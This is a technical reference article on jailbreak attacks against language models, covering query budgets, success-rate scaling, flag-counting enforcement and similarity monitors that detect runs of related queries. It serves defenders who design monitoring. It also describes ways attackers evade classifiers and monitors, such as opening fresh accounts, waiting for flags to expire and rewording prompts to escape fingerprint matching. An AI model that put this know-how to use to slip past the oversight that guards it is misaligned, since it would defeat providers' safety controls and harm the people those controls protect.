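In practice, the success rate climbs more slowly than the formula above predicts, because some requests are much harder than others. If every request had the same chance of success, the rate would soon approach 100%. Suppose instead that each attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of success for half the requests and a 1 in 10,000 chance for the other half. After 50 attempts, nearly all the easy requests and almost none of the hard ones have succeeded, so the success rate is about 50%. After 1,000 attempts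 it is only 55%, and after 10,000 it is about 82%.

Hughes and colleagues found that their results roughly followed a power law,

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b),

where ASR is the attack success rate as a fraction, N is the number of variants, and a and b are constants for each model. Under this law, every tenfold increase in N divides the left-hand side by the same amount.

The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet illustrate the law: 41% at 100 variants and 78% at 10,000. A curve through these two points has a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28. It predicts about 62% at 1,000 variants and 90% only at about 220,000, because each additional percentage point takes more queries than the last.

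A defender could run a small test and use such a curve to estimate how well an attack would do with a larger budget. Hughes and colleagues predicted the results at 10,000 text variants from the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. But the predictions were consistently too low for the models on which the attack eventually did best.

As a possible explanation, *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the exponent rises slowly as the number of attempts grows. In its model, the difficulty of requests follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Very hard requests are then rarer than a power law implies, so the share of requests that still fail shrinks faster. If this is right, a forecast with a fixed exponent underestimates the attacker, and the attack in the example above would need fewer than 220,000 queries.

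Biroli fitted his model to tests with up to 100 variants per request and successfully predicted the results at 10,000 for five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. In most experiments, he added random noise to the language model's internal representation of the request, which an attacker cannot do through a provider's service. He found the same structure when he changed the characters of the request instead. It is still uncertain whether this holds for large commercial models, but a defender who extrapolates from a small test should probably allow for more successful attacks than the power law predicts.

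Both accounts assume that the attempts differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that if neither the wording nor the model's behaviour varies, N attempts amount to one attempt repeated N times. It recommends checking how many distinct replies the attack received. An attack that sends the same request 1,000 times and gets the same reply each time has used 1,000 queries but had only one chance to succeed.

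The same paper measures attacks by the number of queries to the first success. If a request has k successes among M recorded attempts, the expected position of the first success in a random order is

(M + 1)/(k + 1).

With four successes in 100 attempts, this is about 20 queries. The paper reports the median only over requests that succeeded at least once, so an attack could have a median of two queries and still fail on 95 of 100 requests, if it succeeded often on the other five.

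An attacker can also combine random variants with another jailbreak. When Hughes and colleagues placed a long series of examples before each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number of variants needed for a 74% success rate fell from about 6,000 to 274. A query budget in the thousands may therefore apply only to the simplest form of an attack, so defenders can't count on seeing that many queries.

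### Models behind separate classifiers

Many of these tests attacked a model without any separate filter. Hughes and colleagues, for instance, switched off Gemini's optional filter, as they expected an attacker would. Success rates can be much lower when there is a filter the attacker can't remove.

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran ten known attacks and checked whether filters would have caught the prompts or the replies. Nearly every attack was detectable by at least one filter. PAIR, for example, succeeded on 94% of requests against the open model Mistral-7B, but on average only 15% of its attempts got past a filter. Some filters let none of PAIR's attempts through, while one let through 53%. Xin and colleagues conclude that earlier research may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice.

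Tan and colleagues found a similar effect with JSB. Llama Guard, an openly available classifier, reduced JSB's success rate against one open model from 86% to 47% when it checked prompts, and to 28% when it checked replies. They applied the filter only to the final prompt or reply that the attack had selected. A real attacker could keep trying after being blocked, so these results measure how often the filter interrupts an attack, not how many queries an attacker would need to get past it.

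Jailbreaking a model protected by safeguards can take a very large number of queries. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI companies' safeguards by attacking them. According to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), human testers spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and found only one fully successful attack. The hours can't be converted into queries without knowing how quickly the testers worked, but the effort was far greater than the few queries that many attacks need against a model alone.

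AISI's own automated attack used about 660,000 queries to find a universal jailbreak against Constitutional Classifiers and about 800,000 to find one against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The attacks triggered many flags, and the accounts used were exempt from bans.

The exemption matters for interpreting these budgets because, as AISI notes, repeated flags on a standard account would probably lead to a ban. If a provider flagged one query in ten and closed each account after 100 flags, an attacker who made 660,000 queries would lose 660 accounts. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies et al., 2026), the paper behind AISI's announcement, concludes that providers should monitor whole batches of traffic in addition to using filters.

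The large budget covers only the search. AISI tested the finished jailbreaks on harmful questions it had not used in the search, and they worked on many of those too. The effort required also limits who can carry out such a search. AISI spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it with AISI's help.

### The budgets side by side

The table lists the main results in order of budget. The dates refer to the tests, and some of the attacks are older. A cap is the maximum number of queries an attack could make per request. The success rates come from different judges and different sets of requests, so only results from the same paper are directly comparable.

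| Attack | Tested by | Target | Budget | Success rate | What the budget counts | Feedback needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wording | Niloy and Rahaman, Nov 2026 | Seven small open models | 1 | 7.7% to 62.3%, depending on wording | Queries to the target | None |
| Function calling, one try | Liu, Wang and colleagues, Jul 2026 | Six commercial models | 1 | 78.7% and 87.5% | Queries to the target | None |
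| Function calling, with retries | Liu, Wang and colleagues, Jul 2026 | Six commercial models | Average 1.48 and 1.37, cap 9 | 99.7% and 98.3% | Queries to the target, failures included | Replies and a judge's score |
| SLIP | Kulshreshtha and colleagues, Jan 2026 | Eleven models | 7.9 | 94.7% | Target and format-repair calls per success | Replies |
| X-Teaming | Kulshreshtha and colleagues, Jan 2026 | Eleven models | 9.5 | 91.7% | Target and helper calls per success | Replies |
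| ActorBreaker | Kulshreshtha and colleagues, Jan 2026 | Eleven models | 11.7 | 81.8% | Target and helper calls per success | Replies |
| TAP | Kulshreshtha and colleagues, Jan 2026 | Eleven models | 26.4 | 65.0% | Target and helper calls per success | Replies and a judge's score |
| PAIR | Kulshreshtha and colleagues, Jan 2026 | Eleven models | 35.3 | 47.0% | Target and helper calls per success | Replies and a judge's score |
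| JSB | Tan and colleagues, Oct 2026 | Five small open models | Cap 10; cap 40 | 84.4%; 86.8% | Queries to the target | Replies and a judge's scores |
| JSB | Tan and colleagues, Oct 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Cap 5; cap 40 | 14%; 31% | Queries to the target | Replies and a judge's scores |
| Unchanged request, repeated | Nguyen and colleagues, Oct 2026 | Llama 2 | 100 | 50% (strict judge) | Queries to the target | None |
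| Best-of-N | Hughes and colleagues, Dec 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cap 100; cap 10,000 | 41%; 78% | Queries to the target | Only whether to stop |
| Automated search against classifiers | AISI, Feb 2026 | Constitutional Classifiers; GPT-5 input classifier | 660,000; 800,000 | One universal jailbreak for each | Queries used in the search | Whether the classifier blocked the query |

The feedback an attack needs affects the pattern of its queries. PAIR's helper model needs a reply before it can write the next request, so each line of attack produces a sequence of related queries with pauses between them. An attacker using Best-of-N can prepare all the variants in advance and send them at the same time or over several weeks. A monitor that looks for a request, a refusal and a revised request would suit PAIR but could miss Best-of-N, whose variants resemble one another but don't depend on the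 model's replies.

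## Working out whether the alarm comes before success

Whether a monitor raises the alarm in time depends on the attack's query budget, how often the provider's classifier flags the attacker's queries, and how many flags the provider needs before it acts. The illustrative model below, made for this reference, combines these factors. It is not a published result, and its flag rates are assumptions, because jailbreak papers rarely report how many of their queries a provider would have flagged.

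### A race between success and flags

Suppose each query in an attack has one of three outcomes. With probability p, it gets the harmful answer without being flagged by the classifier. With probability f, the classifier flags it and blocks the answer. Otherwise neither happens, for example because the model gives a harmless reply. The alarm sounds at the m-th flag and ends the attack. All queries have the same p and f, and no query's outcome affects another's.

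Queries with neither outcome make the attack longer but don't change which side wins, so the calculation can leave them out. Of the remaining queries, a share f/(p + f) are flags. The alarm comes first only if the first m of them are all flags, so the chance that success comes first is

1 − (f/(p + f))^m.

The table applies this formula to three attacks. The fast attack needs 1.48 queries on average, as in the function-calling attack of Liu, Wang and colleagues. The moderate attack is invented and needs 20 queries on average, so p is 1/20. The slow attack needs 660,000 queries, as in AISI's automated search against Constitutional Classifiers. The last three columns give the chance that the attacker succeeds before the alarm.

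| Attack | p | f (assumed) | Average flags before success | m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 | 9% | 38% | 61% |
| Fast | 0.676 | 0.3 | 0.44 | 69% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |
| Slow | 1/660,000 | 0.5 | 330,000 | 0.0003% | 0.0015% | 0.003% |

Almost any rule works against the slow attack. The provider could wait for 3,300 flags before acting, and the attacker would still have only a 1% chance of succeeding first. The fast attack succeeds on its first query 67.6% of the time, so counting flags can't reliably stop it, even if the classifier flags every unsuccessful query and the provider acts on the first flag. The choice of m matters mainly for attacks between these two.

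The average number of flags before success is f/p, and the formula depends on p and f only through this ratio. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed measuring defences by this quantity, the number of flagged queries before an attack works. But an average can be misleading here. In the moderate attack, the fifth flag comes at query 10 on average, and success would come at query 20 on average if nothing stopped the attacker. The attacker still succeeds before the alarm 38% of the time, because many successes come well before query 20.

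The result for the moderate attack also depends on the assumed flag rate. In the filter tests described in the previous section, an average of 15% of PAIR's attempts got past a filter, which would correspond to f = 0.85. With m = 5, using that value lowers the attacker's chance from 38% to 25%, while using f = 0.1 raises it to 87%.

### Why one flag is not enough

Setting m to 1 gives the attacker the smallest chance, but it would also lock out many ordinary users. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tested detectors on ten months of real user interactions. With weekly retraining, its detector missed only 0.3% of jailbreaks while flagging 0.1% of harmless interactions. That is a low false positive rate, but some users send a great many queries. If a classifier flags 0.1% of harmless queries independently, a developer who sends 1,000 of them has a

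1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

chance of at least one flag. The chance of five or more is only about 0.4%. Moving from m = 1 to m = 5 therefore makes a false alarm against this user about 170 times less likely, while the moderate attacker's chance of success rises from 9% to 38%.

The 0.4% applies to 1,000 queries. After 10,000, the same developer has a 97% chance of collecting five flags, so a provider that never deletes old flags will eventually raise an alarm against nearly every heavy user. To avoid this, the provider has to let flags expire or raise the threshold as the number of queries grows.

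Flag rates also differ between users. If 1% of a security researcher's harmless queries are flagged, the researcher has a 97% chance of getting at least five flags in 1,000 queries. Providers know that their classifiers flag legitimate work in fields like this. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that an additional check on a request does not by itself mean they have broken the rules.

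Real enforcement rules usually allow several violations. Debenedetti and colleagues cite Meta's policy for Facebook, under which an account is barred from posting for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. A provider can also take mild action early and save severe action for stronger evidence. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may first delay a reply while it runs more checks, and it blocks a user completely only for a high-confidence violation. When that page was written, OpenAI could not reverse such a block for an individual user. In the model, m can be 1 for a delay but should be higher for a ban, unless a single flag is very strong evidence.

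Attackers can also open new accounts. If the provider doesn't link them, an attacker with A accounts can collect mA flags before losing the last one, and mA replaces m in the formula. Closing each account at its first flag then gives no more protection against an attacker with five accounts than closing at the fifth flag gives against an attacker with one. Debenedetti and colleagues calculated that, under a seven-violation rule, the ordinary attack on a commercial image detector would have used up about 25 accounts and their redesigned attack about 12.

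### Where the assumptions fail

#### Flags come in clusters

The model treats every attack query as equally likely to draw a flag. But, as noted earlier, variants of a prompt that gets past a filter tend to get past it too. Suppose that half of moderate attackers use a style of prompt that draws a flag 90% of the time and half use one that draws a flag 10% of the time. The average flag rate is still 50%, but with m = 5 the first group succeeds 24% of the time and the second 87%. The overall success rate is 55%, compared with 38% in the simple model, so the clustering of flags favours the attacker in this case. It would also affect the false-alarm calculation, since a harmless user whose work resembles misuse will draw flags in clusters.

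#### Some requests are much harder than others

*Depth, Not Breadth* found that some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, while a large share never succeeded in 100. Difficulty can also vary with subject matter. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's testing, Davies (2025) reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content.

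In the earlier example, p is 0.1 for the easy half of requests and 0.0001 for the hard half, so the average is still about 0.05. With f = 0.5 and m = 5, the attacker succeeds before the alarm on 60% of the easy requests and 0.1% of the hard ones, or 30% overall. Uneven difficulty lowers the attacker's average chance from the simple model's 38% to 30%, but an attacker with an easy request is much more likely to succeed than that model predicts.

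The attacker's chance of success before being flagged also depends on whether they stick with one request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) distinguishes between attackers who pick a new harmful request at random for each query and those who keep trying the same one. In the first case, every query has the average chance of success, so the simple model's 38% still holds. In the second case, an attacker who has picked a difficult request has almost no chance of success on any query but keeps accumulating flags.

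#### Successes come early

In tests, the chance p that an attempt works usually falls over successive attempts rather than staying constant. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), 247 of TAP's 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 came at the attack's first step, which can include several queries. Easy requests succeed first and drop out, leaving the hard ones for later attempts. An attacker may also begin with the most promising approach.

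For the fast attack, a constant p implies that 67.6% of first queries succeed, but the one-query version succeeded on 78.7% of requests. On the other test set, the figures are 73% and 87.5%. If the classifier misses these successful queries, as the model assumes, the attacker's chance of success at m = 1 is at least 79% rather than 69%. Calculating p from an average number of queries can therefore understate the attacker's chance of success when the provider acts after only one or two flags.

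#### Reported averages leave out failures

The error goes the other way when a paper averages only over successes. *PsychJail* (2026) reports that successes of its multi-turn persuasion attack came at turn 1.20 to 1.37 on average, depending on the target. Dividing 1 by these figures would overestimate p.

The error can be large. With f = 0.5 and m = 5, the attacker's chance of succeeding before the alarm is 11% using PAIR's reported average of 88.6 queries against Llama-2-7B-chat, but 1% using the earlier estimate of about 1,025 queries per success, which includes failures.

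#### Staged searches cannot succeed early

AISI's automated attack worked through easier intermediate targets before reaching its real one. Under the simple model, every query has a 1 in 660,000 chance of success, including the first, but a search of this kind has almost no chance until it nears the end. The attacker's 0.0015% chance of succeeding before the alarm at m = 5 is therefore an overestimate, and a monitor with any reasonable threshold would raise the alarm long before the attack succeeded.

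This is only true if the alarm ends the search. An attacker who loses an account may be able to continue from the same point with another. With f = 0.5 and m = 5, the search would use up 66,000 accounts, compared with 660 in the earlier example, where the provider flagged fewer queries and tolerated more flags. Using the finished jailbreak needs a separate calculation, with a much higher p and probably a much lower f.

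### When the flag arrives after the answer

So far, every flag has blocked an answer and counted immediately. Many checks take longer, especially if a person has to review the case. Suppose the attacker can make L more queries between the m-th flag and the provider's response. The attacker then fails only if none of these succeeds either, so the chance of success becomes

1 − (f/(p + f))^m × (1 − p)^L.

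For the moderate attack with m = 5, ten extra queries raise the attacker's chance of success from 38% to 63%. Even if the provider decides to act on the first flag, they raise it from 9% to 46%. The provider can respond much later to the slow attack, since 1,000 extra queries give the attacker only about a 0.15% chance.

L is the delay multiplied by the attacker's speed. At one query a minute, an hour-long review gives an attacker 60 more queries, and the moderate attack then succeeds 97% of the time. A program could send those queries in seconds. Slowing an account as soon as the first flags appear therefore helps even if the provider isn't ready to close it. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company may temporarily revoke a user's access over suspected cyber misuse after human review and warnings. Review and warnings reduce false alarms, but the provider also needs a faster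 restriction.

A late flag does more damage when it concerns the successful answer itself. Suppose the target model gives a harmful answer to half of all queries and the classifier recognises 90% of those answers. The classifier also flags another 5% of all queries, from which the attacker obtains nothing. If it finishes before the attacker sees the reply, the attacker gets an unblocked harmful answer on 5% of queries, and the classifier flags 50%. These are the moderate attack's values, and at m = 1 the attacker succeeds 9% of the time. If the classifier is just as accurate but finishes after the attacker has read the reply, every harmful answer counts as a success, and the attacker succeeds 91% of the time.

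Actual systems fall between these two. OpenAI's documentation notes that an error may interrupt an answer after the user has received part of it. The delayed replies described in *Safety checks* avoid this, because nothing appears if the check fails. OpenAI also sends developers safety alerts that record whether it registered a block, but warns that a registered block does not confirm that the response stopped. A log of registered blocks could therefore overstate how many answers the provider prevented.

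*SafeDream* (2026), which presents a detector for multi-turn jailbreaks, measures timing directly. It reports the number of turns from the alarm to the first harmful reply, which it calls the lead. The lead is positive if the alarm came first and negative if it came too late. The share of attacks with a positive lead corresponds most closely to the model's result. A few very early alarms could make the average lead look good even if most alarms were late.

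### How published models compare

Websites that lock an account after a set number of wrong passwords have faced a similar race for decades. Every wrong guess counts against the attacker, so f = 1 − p and the formula simplifies to 1 − (1 − p)^m. Honest users who mistype their passwords cause false alarms. *DALock* (2020) simulates attackers who know how common each password is and have 180 days to guess. It notes that they might wait several days between guesses to avoid a lockout. A patient jailbreaker could do the same if flags expire. DALock also limits the combined estimated probability of the passwords tried, so guessing a common password uses up more of the allowance than guessing a rare one. A jailbreak monitor could similarly give some flags more weight than others, as likelihood-ratio tests do.

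The closest published model concerns break-ins to computer networks. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers an intruder who has to get through n defences, retrying each until it breaks. Each attempt breaks the current defence with probability p and leads to detection with probability d. Lohn estimates the chance of getting through undetected as

(1 − d)^(n(1 − p)/p),

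where n(1 − p)/p is the average number of failed attempts. In one example, 100,000 attackers each face 15 defences that take an average of 20 attempts to break, with a 5% chance of detection per attempt. The formula puts the chance that at least one attacker gets through at less than 5%.

This calculation treats every attacker as needing exactly the average number of attempts. Some will be lucky and need far fewer, and they are the most likely to escape detection. If the number of attempts varies as it would with a constant p, each attacker's chance becomes

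(p/(1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)))^n.

In the example, each attacker's chance of getting through rises from about 1 in 2.2 million to about 1 in 22,000, and the chance that at least one of the 100,000 gets through is about 99%. Lohn's broader conclusion, that a few more defences can offset a very large increase in attackers, still holds after this correction, because 22 defences would bring the chance of at least one success back below 5%.

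With one defence, the corrected formula is equivalent to the jailbreak model at m = 1 if the classifier flags only failed queries. The moderate attack shows the same danger in using averages. If success always took exactly 20 queries, an alarm at the first flag would come too late in fewer than one in a million attacks, compared with 9% of attacks when the number of queries varies.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, measure the race in time. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. Theirs concerns an inexperienced person who needs many answers from a model over weeks or months to cause large-scale harm. If the person needs r answers and can use Q a day, the work takes r/Q days without safeguards and

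r/Q + E(r)

days with them, where E(r) is the time spent getting around the safeguards. A ban adds to E(r) but doesn't end the attempt, because the person may obtain another account. In the proposed test, the provider therefore doesn't ban its hired attackers. It tells them when it would have done so and adds the estimated time needed to replace the account.

On this view, an alarm after the first harmful answer can still come in time. In an example simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level after a universal jailbreak appears, so a provider that responds within one month prevents most of the harm. They stress that the inputs are highly uncertain and that the argument doesn't work for harms that a few answers or a few days could enable.

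The query model gives a similar result if the attacker needs more than one answer. With m = 5, the fast attack has a 99.7% chance of getting one answer before the alarm. If each answer requires a new attack on the same account, the chance falls to 56% for ten answers and about 10% for twenty. These figures assume that the classifier flags later queries as often as the first ones, which would not be true of a universal jailbreak that it consistently misses.

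## Detecting a run of similar queries

Counting flags works only if the classifier flags some of the attacker's queries. A similarity monitor can raise an alarm even if the classifier flags none, because it compares the queries with one another.

Researchers developed methods for detecting similar queries to protect image classifiers. An attacker looks for a change to a picture that is too small for a person to notice but makes the classifier mislabel it. With only black-box access, the attacker alters the picture slightly, checks the label and tries again. This can take hundreds of thousands of queries, most of them almost identical.

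### Distance to the nearest earlier queries

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a monitor that keeps a separate history for each user. It handles each new query in four steps:

1. An encoder, which is a small neural network, turns the image into a list of 256 numbers. The list works like a position on a map, and images that look alike get positions close together.
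2. The monitor stores this position in the user's history.
3. It measures the distance from the new position to each earlier one, and averages the k smallest distances.
4. If the average is below a threshold, it flags the query. The provider can then clear the history and close the account, either immediately or after a random delay that makes it harder for the attacker to work out which query caused the flag.

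Comparing the pixels directly would be simpler, but rotating a picture by a few degrees changes nearly all of them. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the encoder on pairs of images to minimise

‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²),

where e₁ and e₂ are the positions of an image and an altered copy of it, and e₃ and e₄ those of two different images. Training moves the copies together and pushes different images at least a distance m apart. Positions also take little storage. A user who sent 1,800 images a minute for 100 hours would fill 5.5 gigabytes, which cost about 14 cents a month at 2019 prices.

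The table below gives an invented example with k = 3 and a threshold of 1.0. The user has already sent pictures of a beach, a dog and a car, and now sends three slightly altered copies of the dog picture.

| Query | Distance to beach, dog, car | Distance to earlier altered copies | Mean of the three smallest | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.0, 0.3, 5.7 | None yet | 4.0 | No |
| 5 | 6.1, 0.4, 5.6 | 0.2 | 2.1 | No |
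| 6 | 6.0, 0.5, 5.6 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3 | Yes |

Query 4 is almost identical to the original dog, but its other two neighbours are unrelated pictures, so the mean distance stays high. The detector therefore does not flag a user who uploads the same photograph twice. It flags the fourth dog picture, because a query must have k close neighbours before the mean can fall below the threshold.

Chen and colleagues set k to 50. A larger k lets the provider use a wider threshold at the same false positive rate, but it delays the first flag, and the benefit levelled off around 50. They chose the threshold so that the monitor would flag 0.1% of the classifier's training images if someone sent them in random order. Real users send images that are more alike than a random sample, so the monitor might flag more of them.

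Two standard attacks still succeeded every time against a classifier with this monitor. One took 14,720 queries on average and drew 288 flags, and the other took 325,200 and drew 6,377. Each attack drew about one flag per 51 queries. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) explains that a monitor of this type can flag at most one query in every k + 1, so this one flagged the attacks about as often as it could. Since each flag closes an account, even the shorter attack would use up nearly 300 accounts. The protection therefore depends on how much it costs to open an account.

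### Fingerprints shared across accounts

In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) assumed that attackers have many accounts and, when they lose one, resume where they left off on another. Their monitor of the same name compares each query with recent queries from every account. It compares fingerprints of the images, because measuring the distance to millions of stored images would be slow.

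To make a fingerprint, Blacklight first rounds the pixel values coarsely, which removes very small changes. It then applies a hash function to every run of 20 consecutive values (50 for some image sets). A hash function is a calculation that always turns the same data into the same short code and is impractical to reverse. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels yields 3,053 codes, and Blacklight keeps 50 of them, chosen by numerical order. Changing one pixel affects only the codes for the runs that contain it, so two nearly identical images usually share most of their 50 codes. Blacklight flags a new query if it shares more than 25 codes with any stored query. A secret random value in the calculation stops attackers from working out the fingerprints.

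Blacklight indexes the codes, so it can check a query against 100,000 earlier ones in a few milliseconds. A million fingerprints take up about two gigabytes.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four sets of images, and it detected every attack. It first flagged four of the attacks after two to seven queries on average, and the fifth after 19 to 48. The false positive rate on ordinary test images was below 0.1%. Blacklight refuses the flagged query but leaves the account open, so an innocent user loses one answer to a false alarm. The refusals also deprive the attacker of feedback used to guide the search, and no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

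In a comparison on one image set, Blacklight flagged 69% to nearly 100% of each attack's queries, while the monitor of Chen and colleagues flagged less than 2%. Attackers who kept querying after a flag succeeded 78% to 100% of the time against Chen and colleagues' monitor. The comparison is slightly unfair to that monitor, because one flag in 51 queries is already close to 2%, and each flag was meant to end an account. It may still be enough if accounts are expensive, but a provider with cheap accounts needs a monitor like Blacklight.

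Many jailbreaks need far fewer queries than these image attacks, so Blacklight's results on short attacks are especially relevant. Li and colleagues removed queries from their recorded attacks to simulate more efficient ones. Blacklight detected 89% to 100% of the attacks cut to 50 queries, depending on the type of attack, and 31% to 100% of those cut to ten. The researchers also simulated ideal attacks that needed about three queries on average, and Blacklight detected 81% of them.

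Both monitors eventually delete their history, so an attacker can wait for the deletion and then continue. Li and colleagues estimated that if Blacklight cleared its fingerprints every day, an attacker who stopped at each flag and resumed the next day would need about three years to complete the fastest of the five attacks. A jailbreak that needs only a few queries would take days under the same conditions.

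### Harmless queries that look alike

A wider threshold catches attack queries that are further apart, but it also catches more harmless queries that happen to be similar. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived an upper limit on detection for monitors that flag a query when it is close enough to an earlier one. In slightly simplified notation, it is

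D ≤ P(‖δ‖ ≤ R × M/(1 − F)).

D is the share of attack queries that the monitor detects, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the random change the attacker makes to the picture. M is the average distance between two harmless pictures, and F is the chance that two harmless pictures count as a match. R compares the most the encoder stretches distances with the least. The limit falls if the attacker makes larger changes, if harmless pictures are more alike, or if the provider allows fewer false matches.

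The formula is a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size. Lowering F from 1% to 0.1% changes the right-hand side of the inner inequality by less than 1%. The limit also has little effect until the attacker's changes are at least as large as the typical difference between unrelated images. Hooda and colleagues therefore tested the trade-off on Blacklight and a similar monitor, using a million images from each of two collections. At every threshold they tried, detecting more attack queries meant flagging more harmless ones, and larger changes by the attacker made the trade-off worse.

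Because F describes a single pair of pictures, a long history makes false alarms more likely. Suppose two unrelated queries match with a chance of one in a million. If the monitor compares a new query with 100,000 stored ones and the matches are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%.

A monitor that searches all accounts therefore needs a much stricter definition of a match than one that searches a single user's history.

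The false positive rate also depends on what harmless users send, so a low rate on varied images is weak evidence that the rate will be low for users who send similar ones. Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, ran Blacklight on several sequences of harmless images. It flagged at most 0.16% of the images in three standard collections, but 17% of infrared images taken from aircraft and 25% of successive, nearly identical film frames.

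#### Looking at the changes between queries

Park and colleagues proposed a monitor called GWAD, which examines how each query differs from the one before. It calculates the change from query 1 to query 2 and the change from query 2 to query 3, then the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the changes point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

In a common attack step, the attacker sends the same picture three times, adding a different random noise pattern (u₁, u₂ and u₃) each time. The changes from one query to the next are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂, which both contain u₂ but with opposite signs. Independent noise patterns of equal strength are almost at right angles to each other when the picture has many pixels, so the cosine of the angle between the two changes is close to −0.5. An attack that repeats this step produces a sharp peak at that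 value, while the cosines for harmless sequences were much more spread out. GWAD collects the last 256 cosines in a histogram, and a neural network classifies the histogram as an attack or not.

GWAD detected more than 99.4% of attack queries for each of the six attacks in the main test. It flagged at most 0.03% of images in the standard collections and 1.3% of the aerial pictures. It still flagged 18% of the film frames, so it reduced but did not eliminate false alarms on similar harmless images. It also gathers evidence slowly, because it needs 258 queries to compute 256 cosines.

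#### Looking at the order of the model's outputs

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second check to the search for similar queries. Once the monitor finds a run of at least 15, it checks the probabilities that the classifier gave one label across the run. These tend to drift during an attack because the attacker chooses each query in response to earlier results. In pictures from a security camera, which also resemble one another, the probabilities should vary without such a trend. The monitor uses the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test, to measure whether each value is related to the ones before it, and flags the run if the relationship is too strong to be likely by chance.

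In 100 runs of successive camera pictures, the second check removed every false alarm. On a mixed stream of ImageNet photographs, camera pictures and attack queries, Lee and colleagues compared their monitor with two versions of Blacklight:

| Monitor | Attack queries caught | Reported false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 54% | 0% |
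| Two-stage monitor | 100% | 6% |

Tuning Blacklight eliminated its false positives but also reduced its detections by over a third, the trade-off that Hooda and colleagues described. The two-stage monitor caught more attack queries than either version of Blacklight. Its false positive rate of 6% was far below that of the default settings but above that of the tuned version. How many false alarms this represents is less clear, because Lee and colleagues define the rate in one place as a share of harmless queries and in another as a share of flags. The stream contained 7,000 harmless pictures, so 6% of them would be 420 false alarms, while 6% of the flags would be far fewer.

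#### When attackers adapt

Attackers who adapt their queries to the monitor have defeated similarity checks, including Blacklight's. Defenders have responded by judging the whole sequence of queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new query to the earlier ones it most resembles and examines the shape of the resulting network. An attack tends to branch out around one picture, move a step and branch out again, whereas harmless queries form scattered groups. Adaptive attackers succeeded 4% of the time against this monitor and 78% against Blacklight, and the monitor's false positive rate was 0.04%. In Park and colleagues' tests, four versions of one adaptive attack succeeded at most 5% of the time against GWAD and 75% to 98% against Blacklight. A different adaptive attack escaped GWAD almost completely until Park and colleagues added a similarity check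 that screens queries first. With that check, GWAD detected more than 99% of the attack queries.

In these studies, defenders tested their own monitors. Blacklight also withstood the adaptive attacks its developers tried, so outside attackers need to confirm the newer results.

### From images to text

A brief literature search found no published test of a nearest-neighbour or fingerprint monitor on automated jailbreak searches such as PAIR or Best-of-N. The case for using one on text therefore rests mostly on reasoning. Encouragingly, Brown and colleagues' cross-account monitor caught jailbreak testers who kept reusing variants of the same attack.

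The main difficulty is that a jailbreak prompt can change much more than an attacked picture. Li, Shan and colleagues argue that image attackers can't avoid sending similar queries, because the final picture has to look like the original. A jailbreak prompt, however, can take any form as long as the model gives the harmful answer, so only the goal has to stay the same.

#### Matching words or meaning

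Fingerprints should be easy to adapt to text, since programmers used them to find plagiarism and spam before Blacklight applied them to images. They would suit detecting attacks that send the same request many times with small changes. For example, Best-of-N randomly changes capitalisation, which a monitor could undo by converting all queries to lower case before comparing them.

Fingerprints would do poorly against PAIR, whose helper model rewrites the request. "What time does the last train leave?" and "When is tonight's final departure?" mean the same thing but have no words in common, so their fingerprints would not match. To recognize them as similar, the monitor needs a text encoder that places sentences with similar meanings close together. The method of Chen and colleagues could then work on sentences as it did on pictures.

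But similar meaning is weak evidence of an attack. A pharmacist asking ten questions about safe doses of a drug might produce as tight a group of requests as an attacker seeking a dangerous dose. A long fictional setting can also hide the similarity, because the encoder's output may depend more on the story than on the question inside it. JSB, the attack that Tan and colleagues tested, starts from four different approaches. If the encoder places these far apart, ten queries spread evenly over them leave only two or three in each group, too few for a flag even at k = 3.

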